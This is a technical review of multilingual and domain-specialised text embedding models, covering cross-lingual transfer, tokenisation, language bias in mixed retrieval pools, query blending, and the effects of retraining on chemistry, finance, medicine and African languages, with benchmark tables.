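Training pairs in one language can improve search in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Yu and colleagues tested the extent of this transfer while building Arctic-Embed 2.0. Their contrastive pretraining data consisted of 1.41 billion pairs in seven European languages. They saved copies of the medium-sized model at intervals and tested each on MIRACL's Wikipedia searches, before and after fine-tuning.

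The main comparison is between the copy at 8,000 training steps and the one at 130,000. With 32,768 pairs per step, the first had processed about 260 million pairs and the second about 4.3 billion, or three passes through the data. In the fine-tuned models, the benefit of pretraining peaked within the first 10,000 steps, and then scores in most languages outside the pretraining data declined:

| Language | In the pretraining data? | Change from 8,000 to 130,000 steps |
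|---|---|---|
| English | yes | +3.1% |
| French | yes, 13.8% of pairs | −2.9% |
| Korean | no | −5.9% |
| Finnish | no | −6.7% |
| Russian | no | −6.8% |
| Japanese | no | −6.9% |
| Chinese | no | −13.3% |

These are percentages of the earlier score, not points. A model that scored 50 in Chinese would fall to about 43.

This probably happens because every training step adjusts parameters that all the languages share. Steps that make the model better at matching English and German pairs can damage what it had learned about Chinese, and the training data has no Chinese pairs to correct the damage.

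That explanation doesn't cover French, which had about 195 million pairs and still did worse. Yu and colleagues call this surprising. The loss is small and comes from a single training run, so it may not mean much, but it suggests that having many pairs doesn't always prevent a loss.

Fine-tuning also changed the result for English. Without it, the longer-trained copy scored 18.3% worse in English than the earlier one, so a developer who tested models only before fine-tuning would have stopped training too soon.

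### Does adding languages make English worse?

If languages compete inside a model, English should suffer when developers add others. Several families of models have an English version and a multilingual one, and Yu and colleagues list their scores on MTEB's English retrieval tasks:

| Family | English version | Multilingual version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, large | 52.1 | 48.8 | −3.3 |
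| GTE, base | 54.0 | 51.1 | −2.9 |
| E5, base | 50.2 | 48.9 | −1.3 |
| Arctic-Embed, large | 56.0 | 55.6 | −0.4 |
| Arctic-Embed, medium | 54.9 | 55.4 | +0.5 |
| E5, large | 50.6 | 51.4 | +0.8 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but IBM's newer Granite models show a similar loss of 3.8 points. The loss isn't inevitable, since half of the pairs in the table show little or none. The two versions in a pair also differ in more than their languages, so even the larger losses may have another cause.

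Yu and colleagues looked for the cost in their own training. In shorter runs of 13,000 steps, they switched each of the three stages between English-only and multilingual:

| Language model | Contrastive pretraining | Fine-tuning | English retrieval | MIRACL, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 52.6 | 11.4 |
| English | English | multilingual | 53.2 | 26.8 |
| multilingual | English | English | 52.4 | 48.6 |
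| multilingual | English | multilingual | 53.2 | 58.8 |
| multilingual | multilingual | English | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| multilingual | multilingual | multilingual | 52.9 | 59.4 |

The English scores hardly change, while the MIRACL scores depend most on the underlying language model. Starting from a multilingual model raised the MIRACL score from 11.4 to 48.6, even though every training pair was still in English. Multilingual pairs in the two later stages added another 10.8 points. For a language the model doesn't know at all, ordinary text seems to matter more than search pairs. The stronger correlation with pairs in *ALEE* is consistent with this, since gte-multilingual-base had already trained on text in the languages of that comparison.

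Yu and colleagues then tested whether their English scores had held up only because they had chosen European languages. They hypothesised that training on more distant languages, such as Chinese, would lower English scores. They took 19.6 million English pairs and added the same number of pairs in German, Spanish or Chinese. Each mixed model trained on 314 million examples in total, half of them English.

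Halfway through its training, the English-only model had processed as much English as the mixed models, so comparing it with them at that point shows the effect of adding a language. By the end of its training, it had processed as many examples in total as they had, so comparing them then shows the effect of replacing half the English with another language.

Chinese raised the English scores in both comparisons, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. It also helped more than German or Spanish did on English retrieval and on MIRACL. It sometimes helped more on CLEF too, although CLEF tests German and Spanish but not Chinese.

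With distance between languages ruled out, Yu and colleagues favoured data quality as the explanation. They had rejected noisy multilingual sources and kept a multilingual pair only if another embedding model ranked the right document in the top 20 of about three million. Other developers' English scores could have suffered if they had to use worse pairs for languages in which good ones are scarce.

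This is still a hypothesis, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study low-quality data extensively. The Chinese experiment changed the source of the text as well as the language. The Chinese pairs came from a collection made for training embedding models, while the German and Spanish pairs were news headlines matched with their articles. A direct test would train the same model on equal amounts of clean and noisy pairs in one language. The experiment also did not test whether adding languages can exhaust a model's capacity, because it never mixed more than two.

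### The curse of multilinguality

The idea that a model has limited capacity for languages comes from work on language models. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues trained models on growing numbers of languages. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their finding that languages with little text benefit at first from sharing a model with others, especially related languages that have a lot of text. But if the model stays the same size, adding more languages eventually lowers its performance on the well-resourced ones. This is called the curse of multilinguality, and a larger model can delay it.

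On this account, the curse of multilinguality hurts performance in languages with plenty of text. It could explain why a multilingual model is worse at English than an English-only model, but it explains less well why the same multilingual model is worse at Swahili than at English.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) supports the idea that more data doesn't remove the curse of multilinguality. It covers models that rewrite informal spelling in standard form. On average, performance peaked at two or three languages. At twelve languages it had fallen by about 40% when each added language brought more training data, and by about 52% when the total amount of data was fixed. But correcting spelling is very different from comparing meanings, and Yu and colleagues saw no comparable loss with seven languages.

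The length of the vectors is unlikely to explain why a model serves some languages worse than others. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that the minimum count of numbers a vector needs for a model to handle every language well and align them with each other grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore takes about as many extra numbers as going from 10 to 100. They conclude that the losses in practice come from data and training conditions. But their proof concerns the space of vectors, and a small network could still lack the parameters to compute good vectors for every language.

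Within a model family, larger models do perform better. On the *ALEE* tests, Qwen3 Embedding scored 69.1 with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 4 billion and 80.1 with 8 billion. But LaBSE, an older model with fewer than 600 million parameters, scored 87.9. Its developers trained it to match sentences with their translations, which is close to what these tests require, and for that skill the training mattered more than size.

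### Token counts by language

Tokenisers split some languages into far more tokens than others. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), Odia, an Indian language with its own script, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters. Languages with little text generally need more tokens, but a non-Latin script is a stronger predictor of a high token count.

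Michail and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower for languages whose texts split into more tokens. They counted tokens with the tokeniser of XLM-R, a language model that several of the 14 models build on. The rank correlations between a language's median token count per text and accuracy were −0.52, −0.79 and −0.71 on the three test sets.

They report a correlation of −0.99 between token counts and scores across six written varieties of Romansh, a language with about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland. However, the figures they list give only about −0.7. The token counts range only from 58 to 65, which is too narrow to show much about the effect of splitting text into more tokens.

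These correlations don't show that splitting causes the low scores, because the languages that tokenisers split most usually also have little training text. *The Token Tax* (2025) notes the same problem in its results for ten language models. In all 50 comparisons, the models' accuracy fell as tokens per word rose, but only 12 of these results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

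Other comparisons between embedding models disagree on whether a tokeniser better suited to a language goes with better performance. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) finds that an Amharic model splits words less than the large Arctic model and retrieves better, but the Amharic model was also trained specifically for that language. *SEA-BED* (2025) compares the two best and two worst models for Southeast Asian languages and finds that those with more of the region's vocabulary in their tokenisers did not score significantly higher.

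*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenisers, keeping everything else the same, and measures how well language models predict text. The choice of tokeniser mattered most for languages with little training text, and these languages also suffered most when they were left out of the tokeniser's training data. But giving them a larger share of that data made predictions in them worse. So tokenisers can cause some of the gap between languages, at least in language models.

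Yu and colleagues tried replacing the XLM-R tokeniser with Llama 3's newer one in embedding models and found no significant improvement. They focused mainly on European languages, which tokenisers already handle fairly well, so the result may not hold for Odia or Amharic.

### Language bias in mixed pools

When a collection holds documents in several languages, an embedding model may rank documents in the query's language above better answers in other languages. The training method can cause this bias. *MIMO* describes an experiment that trained two language models, XLM-R and mmBERT, on the same number of search pairs in 14 languages. In one version, the query and document in each pair were in the same language, and in another they were always in different languages. The MIMO method also uses pairs in different languages, but first trains the model to reproduce the English vectors of Qwen3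 Embedding 8B.

| Training | XLM-R, mixed pool | XLM-R, one language | mmBERT, mixed pool | mmBERT, one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same language | 31.4 | 38.3 | 30.9 | 37.9 |
| Pairs in different languages | 53.2 | 40.0 | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| MIMO | 60.7 | 44.2 | 58.1 | 39.5 |

The scores are nDCG@20 for mixed pools and nDCG@10 for search within one language. Training on pairs in different languages raised the mixed-pool score by more than 20 points but hardly changed search within one language. Language bias is therefore a major cause of failure in mixed pools, but it probably explains little of the gap between searching Swahili documents in Swahili and English documents in English. (The further gain from MIMO is harder to interpret, because its models also learned from a much stronger one.)

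Among finished models, bge-m3's large average lead over multilingual-e5-large-instruct in mixed pools hides a reversal on two of the six tests:

| Test | Documents in the query's language? | bge-m3 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 14 languages | yes | 84.0 | 40.8 |
| XQuAD, 8 languages | yes | 89.9 | 48.6 |
| MLQA, 7 languages | yes | 57.3 | 35.8 |
| MultiEuP, 6 languages | yes | 43.8 | 24.3 |
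| NeuCLIR 2022, Chinese and Russian | no | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| NeuCLIR 2023, Chinese and Russian | no | 40.0 | 49.3 |

The NeuCLIR queries are in English and none of the documents are. The E5 model leads by 9 to 12 points on these tests, so it can clearly match texts across languages. Its low scores on the other tests suggest that it ranks documents in the query's language too high when they are available. The size of its lead is uncertain because the two NeuCLIR tests have only 49 and 63 queries.

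A simple change to the search also points to bias. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) tested collections in Arabic and English, taking the 10 nearest passages in each language instead of the 20 nearest overall. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 5% for bge-m3 and about 20% for multilingual E5. The vectors stayed the same, so E5 had already represented many of the right passages well enough to find them among others in their language, but they had ranked below passages in the other language. A company with documents in two languages can make this change without retraining anything.

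### Blending queries in two languages

If the language of a query affects its vector, a blend of two languages might find documents that neither would find alone. Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026), in *When Does Mixing Help?*, tested this by embedding a query in two languages and combining the vectors:

$$v=(1-w)\,e_1+w\,e_2$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the vectors of the two versions and $w$ is the weight of the second. The system rescales $v$ to length 1 and searches with it as usual. The test collection was MS MARCO, machine-translated into other languages, and the main model was bge-m3.

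Among 14 widely used languages, the best blend beat the better single query in 88 of 105 settings, but only by 0.7 points on average. The gains were larger when Zhu and colleagues blended English with low-resource languages. For documents in these languages, nDCG@10 rose by 4.33 points on average:

| Document language | Gain from blending with English | Share of English in the best blend |
|---|---|---|
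| Amharic | +7.0 | 50% |
| Sinhala | +4.6 | 50% |
| Swahili | +4.3 | 70% |
| Nepali | +2.9 | 50% |
| Khmer | +2.8 | 50% |

When the collection contained English documents, with or without the other language, blending brought no clear gain.

The researchers picked the best share of English on the same queries they used for scoring, which inflates these gains, though probably only slightly. When they picked the share on separate queries for the 14 main languages, the gain fell from 0.76 to 0.72 points.

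A bigger problem is that the low-resource queries and documents were all machine-translated from English. The English query is the original, so adding its vector may partly undo translation errors that a native speaker's query wouldn't contain. The documents also keep some English names and abbreviations. When Zhu and colleagues removed texts containing Latin letters, the gain for Arabic documents fell from 2.9 points to 1.1.

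Blending could work simply because it averages out errors. Suppose each query vector consists of the true meaning, with length 1, plus an error at right angles to it. If the error has length 0.5, the vector's cosine similarity to the true meaning is 1/√1.25 = 0.89. Averaging two such vectors whose errors are also at right angles to each other shrinks the error to 0.35 and raises the similarity to 0.94. If the English vector has an error of 0.1, its similarity is 0.995, and blending it with a vector whose error is 0.5 lowers the similarity to 0.97. This would explain why blending with English helps other languages but doesn't help English.

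In all 70 settings of the main study with documents in one language, the query in that language beat the query in the other language. If averaging were the whole explanation, an English query on its own should be best for documents in any language. The vectors must therefore be imperfectly aligned across languages. A half-and-half blend may work well because it combines a better representation of the meaning with a closer match to the documents' language.

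An experiment with models that match captions to images separates these two effects. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify a caption's language from its vector more than 99% of the time. They then removed the part of the vector that the classifier relied on, which reduced its accuracy to chance. Retrieval scores in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu hardly changed, falling from 44.1% to 43.0% in one model and from 21.7% to 21.6% in the other. This suggests that something other than the language signal makes the captions' vectors poor. Images have no language, so the test doesn't measure bias between documents.

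In the first model, averaging the vectors of the same caption in six well-resourced languages raised accuracy from 78.1% to 95.5%. Han and colleagues also took the internal vector that summarises a Swahili caption, three layers before the end of the network, and replaced it with the one for the caption's English translation. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as for English captions. The Swahili captions had therefore lost much of their meaning before those last layers. Han and colleagues don't claim to know why, and still list the amount of training data and the tokeniser among the possible causes.

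## What happens when models are retrained on the missing text?

If a model does badly on chemistry because its training lacked something, adding it should improve the model's scores. Retraining can therefore test explanations that benchmark scores alone can't distinguish.

Extra training usually supplies several things at once: new words, new kinds of query, new examples of what counts as a match, and practice at the benchmark's own tasks. A higher score shows that at least one of these helped, but to find out which, researchers have to vary only one of them or give a second model the same amount of training on other text.

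### Chemistry: new pairs or new tokens?

In *ChEmbed*, Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) retrained nomic-embed-text-v1, a general model with 137 million parameters, on chemistry with and without a chemical vocabulary. Real chemistry searches paired with answers are scarce, so they collected about 1.7 million passages from papers, preprints and PubChem, a database of compounds. They used OpenAI language models to write a matching question for nearly every passage.

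The team put 900 chemical word pieces into unused slots in the tokeniser's vocabulary. The original tokeniser cuts "acetaminophen" into "ace", "tam", "ino", "ph" and "en". The new one cuts it into "acet", "amino" and "phen", which correspond to parts of the molecule.

The test has 5,000 questions, each written by a different language model about one of 69,457 paragraphs from the preprint server ChemRxiv. The scores are mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results:

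| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.1 | – |
| Chemistry pairs, original tokeniser | 87.9 | +9.8 |
| Chemistry pairs and new tokens, everything trained together | 86.9 | +8.8 |
| Chemistry pairs and new tokens, vectors of the old tokens frozen | 87.8 | +9.7 |
| Chemistry pairs and new tokens, new tokens trained first | 88.2 | +10.1 |

Almost all of the gain came from the pairs. Adding the new tokens changed the score by somewhere between a one-point drop and a 0.3-point rise, so broken-up names were not the main obstacle here. The retrained model also beat Qwen3 Embedding 8B, which scored 84.6 with about 55 times as many parameters.

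The pairs seem to have taught the model to tell chemistry passages apart. The average cosine similarity between two ChemRxiv passages fell from 0.57 before retraining to 0.03 afterwards. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that this drop caused the better scores. DPR also had trouble telling passages about birthplaces apart.

The new tokens look more useful in another of their tests, which requires finding every compound with a given role, such as blocking a particular clotting factor, among 44,887 PubChem descriptions. Average precision, which rewards ranking all the correct records near the top, rose from 17.6 to 20.3 with the pairs alone and to 31.5 with both the pairs and the new tokens. But the version with new tokens also followed a different training schedule, and both retrained versions had trained on the source of the descriptions. When the team deleted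 the role's name from the descriptions, the general model's score fell to 5.2 and the score of the version with new tokens fell to 9.1. Most of that version's advantage therefore depended on matching the role's name.

### Finance: a small set of artificial examples

Tang and Yang needed far less data for Fin-E5. They retrained e5-mistral-7b-instruct on 12,800 examples (100 steps of 128 each), about two thirds of the 19,467 they had prepared.

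The financial training data started from question-and-answer pairs about investing. A language model named a likely user of each text, such as a risk manager or a pension fund manager, and wrote a request that person might make. A language model then wrote a document to answer the request. The financial documents were therefore artificial, like the requests, whereas the chemistry passages were not.

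| Task | General model | Fin-E5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 64.5 | 75.7 | +11.2 |
| Pair classification | 73.9 | 80.1 | +6.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 38.0 | 43.4 | +5.4 |
| Retrieval | 67.5 | 71.1 | +3.6 |
| Reranking | 98.8 | 99.0 | +0.2 |
| Clustering | 57.8 | 56.5 | −1.3 |
| Summarisation | 52.8 | 48.0 | −4.8 |
| Average | 64.8 | 67.7 | +2.9 |

Classification contributes 1.6 of the 2.9 points. A bank that only wants better search would gain 3.6 points, and one that groups documents by topic would do slightly worse.

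So few examples are very unlikely to have taught a model of this size many new financial terms. It probably already knew most of them and learned which differences between financial texts matter, such as whether a sentence is good or bad news for a company. FinBERT's result supports this reading. It was trained on financial text but not on pairs, and it scored only 11.0 on financial retrieval, far below general models trained on pairs.

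### Medicine: when more training stops helping

The two million medical pairs that Khodadad and colleagues used to turn GTE Base into MedTE helped clustering most, raising its score from 28 to 38, while retrieval rose from 41 to 45. The number of training pairs from each source gives a rough test of whether the gains went where the new data did:

| Source | Training pairs | Change in score on texts from this source |
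|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts (PubMed) | 572,300 | −3 |
| Clinical trial registrations | 378,800 | +9 |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC-IV) | 311,400 | +8 |
| Preprints (bioRxiv and medRxiv) | 231,400 | −3 and −4 |
| Indian medical entrance questions | 151,000 | 0 |
| Consumer health questions | 8,500 | 0 |
| US medical licensing questions | 5,300 | +6 |
| Wikipedia | 0 | +2 |
| Full-text papers (PubMed Central) | 0 | −1 |

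The score on PubMed fell even though it supplied the most training pairs, while the score on licensing questions rose six points with 5,300 questions. The general model's earlier training seems to matter more than the amount of new data. That training probably included many titles matched with abstracts, but few hospital notes.

Training for longer did not help either. The average benchmark score peaked near step 6,000 and had fallen by step 8,000, although the training loss was still decreasing. Each step used 1,024 pairs, so the model finished its third pass through the data at about the peak and its fourth at the end of training. Simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the decline, because the loss on held-out pairs also kept falling.

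The loss and the benchmark measure different things. The loss falls as the model gets better at matching a text to its true partner, such as a title to the first sentence of its abstract, within a batch of texts from the same source. The benchmark also tests whether the model can group diseases and recognise paraphrases. Past a certain point, getting better at matching seems to have made the model worse at these other tasks. A hospital that retrains a model should therefore test it on the hospital's own searches at intervals during training, rather than wait for the loss to level off.

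Khodadad and colleagues published the version from step 8,000, which scored some points below the peak. Its score is more trustworthy than the peak score, because choosing the best step by its benchmark result would have tuned the model to that benchmark.

### African languages: translated sentence pairs

To build AfriE5, Uemura and colleagues started with multilingual-e5-large-instruct and English sentence pairs for natural language inference. They machine-translated the pairs into nine African languages and discarded the worse translations using a program that estimates translation quality, which left about 60,000 examples. Each example appeared in four forms: both sentences in the African language, both in English, only the first in English, and only the second in English. They also trained the model to match a cross-encoder's relevance scores.

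The average over the nine languages rose from 62.0 to 63.7, and the average over all 59 languages in AfriMTEB rose from 61.3 to 62.4. Because the training covered only nine languages, the gain over all 59 suggests that some of the benefit transferred. But half of that gain comes from pair classification, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as it was in the training data. The other seven task types gained 0.6 points on average, and retrieval gained 1.3.

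The team also varied the data while keeping the rest of the training fixed. These averages cover the nine languages and leave out retrieval:

| Training data | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Loose quality filter | about 433,000 | 62.5 |
| Chosen filter | about 60,000 | 63.2 |
| Chosen filter, no pairs that mix languages | – | 62.3 |
| Strict filter | about 7,500 | 58.3 |

Training on seven times as many examples gave a slightly lower score when more of them were badly translated. This fits the suggestion by Yu and colleagues that poor pairs, not the number of languages, harm multilingual models. But cleaning has a limit, because the strictest filter left too few examples to learn from.

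### Artificial data for low-resource languages

An improvement after retraining could come from the language of the new data or simply from more training in comparing sentences. Basoz, Horne and Opper (2026) help to separate these two causes in *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages*. As a baseline, they fine-tuned two multilingual language models, XLM-R and mmBERT, on 275,000 human-written English examples and tested them in seven other languages. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the same number of artificial examples made for each language.

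Each artificial example starts from a real sentence in the target language, taken mostly from the web. The language model Gemma 3 then adds a sentence that follows from it, which serves as the match, and one that contradicts it, which serves as the hard negative. The team tried three ways of getting these from Gemma:

- **Prompting** gives it instructions and five English examples, and asks for sentences in the target language.
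- **Adapter composition** adds small sets of extra weights to it. One set comes from training on the task in English, and the others shift its output from English towards the target language.
- **XL-LoRA** trains it to take a sentence in another language and write both partners in English, the language it writes best. This training used 14 languages, and only Hindi was also among the seven in the tests.

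The scores are nDCG@10, averaged over the two language models and the languages in each test:

| Training examples | MIRACL | IndicQA | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 15.4 | 8.5 |
| Target-language sentences matched with themselves | 9.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 |
| English examples written by people | 19.4 | 48.7 | 64.8 |
| Artificial, prompting | 15.6 | 48.5 | 59.4 |
| Artificial, adapter composition | 19.6 | 52.7 | 66.3 |
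| Artificial, XL-LoRA | 20.2 | 53.8 | 73.2 |

Training on text in the target language does little by itself. The second row uses the same target-language sentences as the artificial examples, but unpaired, and it scores far below the English examples, which contain no target-language text. Both language models had already been trained on many languages and mostly lacked training in telling matches from non-matches.

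Prompting did worse than the English baseline on all three tests, though only by 0.2 points on IndicQA. Basoz and colleagues found German and Russian words in the middle of Gemma's Turkish sentences. Gemma also tended to write the contradicting sentence by adding a "not" and keeping the other words, which gives the embedding model a narrow range of examples of how meanings can differ.

XL-LoRA's advantage over the English baseline depends on the test. It is less than a point on MIRACL, about five points on IndicQA and more than eight on Belebele. The Belebele scores for each language, averaged over the two language models, show who benefits:

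| Language | English examples | XL-LoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 36.0 | 62.4 | +26.4 |
| Telugu | 54.1 | 65.1 | +11.0 |
| Marathi | 64.9 | 72.8 | +7.9 |
| Hindi | 65.2 | 70.5 | +5.3 |
| Korean | 75.9 | 79.7 | +3.9 |
| Afrikaans | 76.7 | 80.6 | +3.9 |
| Indonesian | 81.0 | 81.4 | +0.4 |

The artificial examples helped more in languages where the English ones had worked less well. Hausa gained 26 points, which is too much to be explained by high-scoring languages having less room to improve. Because the tokeniser and model size stayed the same, this gain is good evidence that a shortage of pairs involving Hausa was a major part of the problem.

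The MIRACL results suggest that the same should not be expected for every kind of search. Hindi and Korean scores were slightly lower with XL-LoRA than with English examples, and no method averaged far above 20. All the examples train the model to compare short sentences, whereas MIRACL tests whether it can find the Wikipedia passage that answers a question. Adding the missing language without examples that match questions to passages left most of the problem unsolved.

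When the team used machine translations instead of high-quality ones, the final embedding models lost only 1.1 points on Belebele and 3.5 points of recall on MIRACL. This is a smaller difference than the team implies by calling high-quality translations crucial for training Gemma.

### A company's own idea of a match

Retraining on a company's own data can test whether the company's idea of relevance was missing from the model's earlier training. *Multilingual Information Retrieval with a Monolingual Knowledge Base* (Zhuang, Gupta and Beniwal, 2025) looks at customer service at Amazon, where many Indian customers mix Hindi and English in one sentence. The system has to match such a query with an earlier English one that had the same purpose, such as asking about a refund.

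The team had about 32,000 English transcripts for training, each with a label for the customer's purpose. A language model translated them into mixed Hindi and English, and the team paired each translation with an English transcript that had the same label. It also had 10,000 unlabelled transcripts in the mixed language, for which a language model invented matching and non-matching queries. They fine-tuned multilingual-e5-base on each set and on both:

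| Training data | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Translated transcripts with the company's labels | 66.4 |
| Queries invented by a language model | 35.5 |
| Both | 66.5 |

The invented queries started from real customers' language, but their matches reflected what a language model treated as similar, not the company's categories. Fine-tuning on them worked far worse than fine-tuning on the labelled data. The comparison favours the labelled data, because most of the test queries resemble it and there were more than three times as many labelled transcripts. Zhuang and colleagues also don't give the model's score before fine-tuning here, so the size of the gain from fine-tuning is unknown.

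The choice of non-matching examples also affected the score. Using only the most similar categories as hard negatives gave 56.1, while using random categories gave 65.2. A company with little data may do better with a simple mixture than with the hardest examples it can find.

### Do the specialists merely fit their own benchmarks?

Most of these models were trained and tested on text from overlapping sources. ChEmbed was trained on 139,057 ChemRxiv paragraphs and tested on other ChemRxiv paragraphs, with the two sets separated by licence. Its training data also include the titles and abstracts of 30,378 preprints, about as many as the whole ChemRxiv collection contains, so the model had probably been trained on the abstracts of the papers whose paragraphs it later had to find.

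Tang and Yang developed Fin-E5 from a question-and-answer set from InvestLM, an earlier project of theirs with a colleague. Three of the eight classification datasets used to test the model also come from InvestLM. They checked that no items overlapped, but the test labels may still reflect the same view of finance as the training data. The model gained most on classification, and they don't break that gain down by dataset, which would show whether the shared source contributed to it.

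In medicine, eight of the benchmark's ten sources also supplied training pairs for MedTE. On the other two, MedTE gained two points (Wikipedia) and lost one (full-text papers). The paper mentions Wikipedia among its training sources, but its list of training pairs includes none from Wikipedia and adds up to the full total. There is therefore hardly any sign of a general improvement in medicine on sources the model had not trained on. MedEmbed's lead over the general BGE model also did not extend to questions about rare cases.

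ChEmbed did not improve results on the chemistry questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which are answered by searching encyclopaedia articles. The score of the version with the original tokeniser fell from 72.8 to 67.2. The two sets have only 27 and 18 queries, so the fall could be due to chance, but a ten-point gain like the one on preprints should have been visible. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell the general model's vectors for preprint passages from those for encyclopaedic ones with 96% accuracy, and with 94% when the passages had similar lengths. Chemistry text is therefore of at least two kinds, and training on one did not help with the other.

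*AfrIFact* tested AfriE5 independently and found it slightly worse than the model it started from at searching within one African language. But AfriE5 scored almost twice as high in the mixed pool when all eleven versions counted. Its training had included many pairs with one sentence in English and one in an African language, and it improved at matching across languages, not at African languages in general.

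The artificial data from Basoz and colleagues do best on this question. They pair web sentences with invented partners. Although none of this text comes from the three retrieval tests, training on it clearly improved results on two of them.

### Forgetting, and merging as a remedy

Retraining can damage skills the model had before, as when longer training on European pairs worsened search in Chinese. This effect is known as forgetting, and ChEmbed provides the clearest figures for specialist models. These are for the version with the original tokeniser:

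| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, chemistry preprints | 78.1 | 87.9 | +9.8 |
| Search, ten general datasets | 54.4 | 46.7 | −7.7 |
| Classification, general | 68.4 | 69.8 | +1.4 |
| Clustering, general | 45.8 | 43.4 | −2.4 |
| Classification, chemistry | 83.8 | 80.7 | −3.1 |
| Clustering, chemistry | 60.7 | 50.8 | −9.9 |

The model lost almost as much on general search as it gained on preprints. Even within chemistry, it became ten points worse at clustering texts. One possible reason is that search and clustering work best with different arrangements of the vectors. Finding one paragraph among 69,457 is easier when every paragraph is far from the others, but clustering needs paragraphs on the same topic to stay close. MedTE improved at clustering, though, so the conflict depends on the training pairs.

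Neither Tang and Yang nor Khodadad and colleagues report scores on general text after retraining, so it is unclear how much the other specialised models' performance on it fell. Fin-E5's may have fallen little because its training was short, but this is a guess.

Model merging is one proposed remedy. It combines the weights of the general model and the specialist one by one:

$$w=(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{general}}+\alpha\,w_{\text{specialist}}$$

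Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the general model, setting it to 1 gives the specialist, and a value in between may keep much of both models' abilities. The two models must have the same architecture, and merging works best when one is a further-trained version of the other. Merging requires no further training, so a developer can easily try several values of $\alpha$ on a set of general and specialised searches.

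There is little evidence that merging prevents forgetting. IBM's merged multilingual Granite model still trails the English-only version on English retrieval. Basoz and colleagues also added and subtracted weights to compose adapters, and beat their English baseline by 0.2 to 4.0 points on retrieval. Their result shows such arithmetic can combine a task with a language, but they applied it to the model that writes the examples and weren't trying to prevent forgetting. The ChEmbed, Fin-E5 and MedTE papers don't report trying a merge.

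Another option is to mix general pairs into the new training data. The mixed English and Chinese training by Yu and colleagues suggests that this can work. A company that only needs better search in one collection can avoid the problem by using the specialised model there and the general model everywhere else. The company then has to keep separate indexes, because vectors from different models can't be compared.

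### Which explanations do the experiments support?

| Experiment | Explanation it supports | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| ChEmbed | Too few pairs from the field's literature, much more than broken-up names | Chemists' idea of relevance from the style of questions that language models write |
| Fin-E5 | A different idea of which texts belong together | Better handling of finance from practice at the benchmark's types of task |
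| MedTE | Kinds of text that general training rarely includes, such as hospital notes | Unfamiliar terms from unfamiliar kinds of match |
| AfriE5 | Weak matching between African languages and English | The effects of the languages, the inference task and the cross-encoder's scores |
| Artificial data for low-resource languages | Too few training pairs involving the language, especially for Hausa and Telugu | Better knowledge of the language from better matching with English |
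| Customer queries in Hindi and English | A company's own idea of a match | The value of the labels from their larger number and their resemblance to the test |
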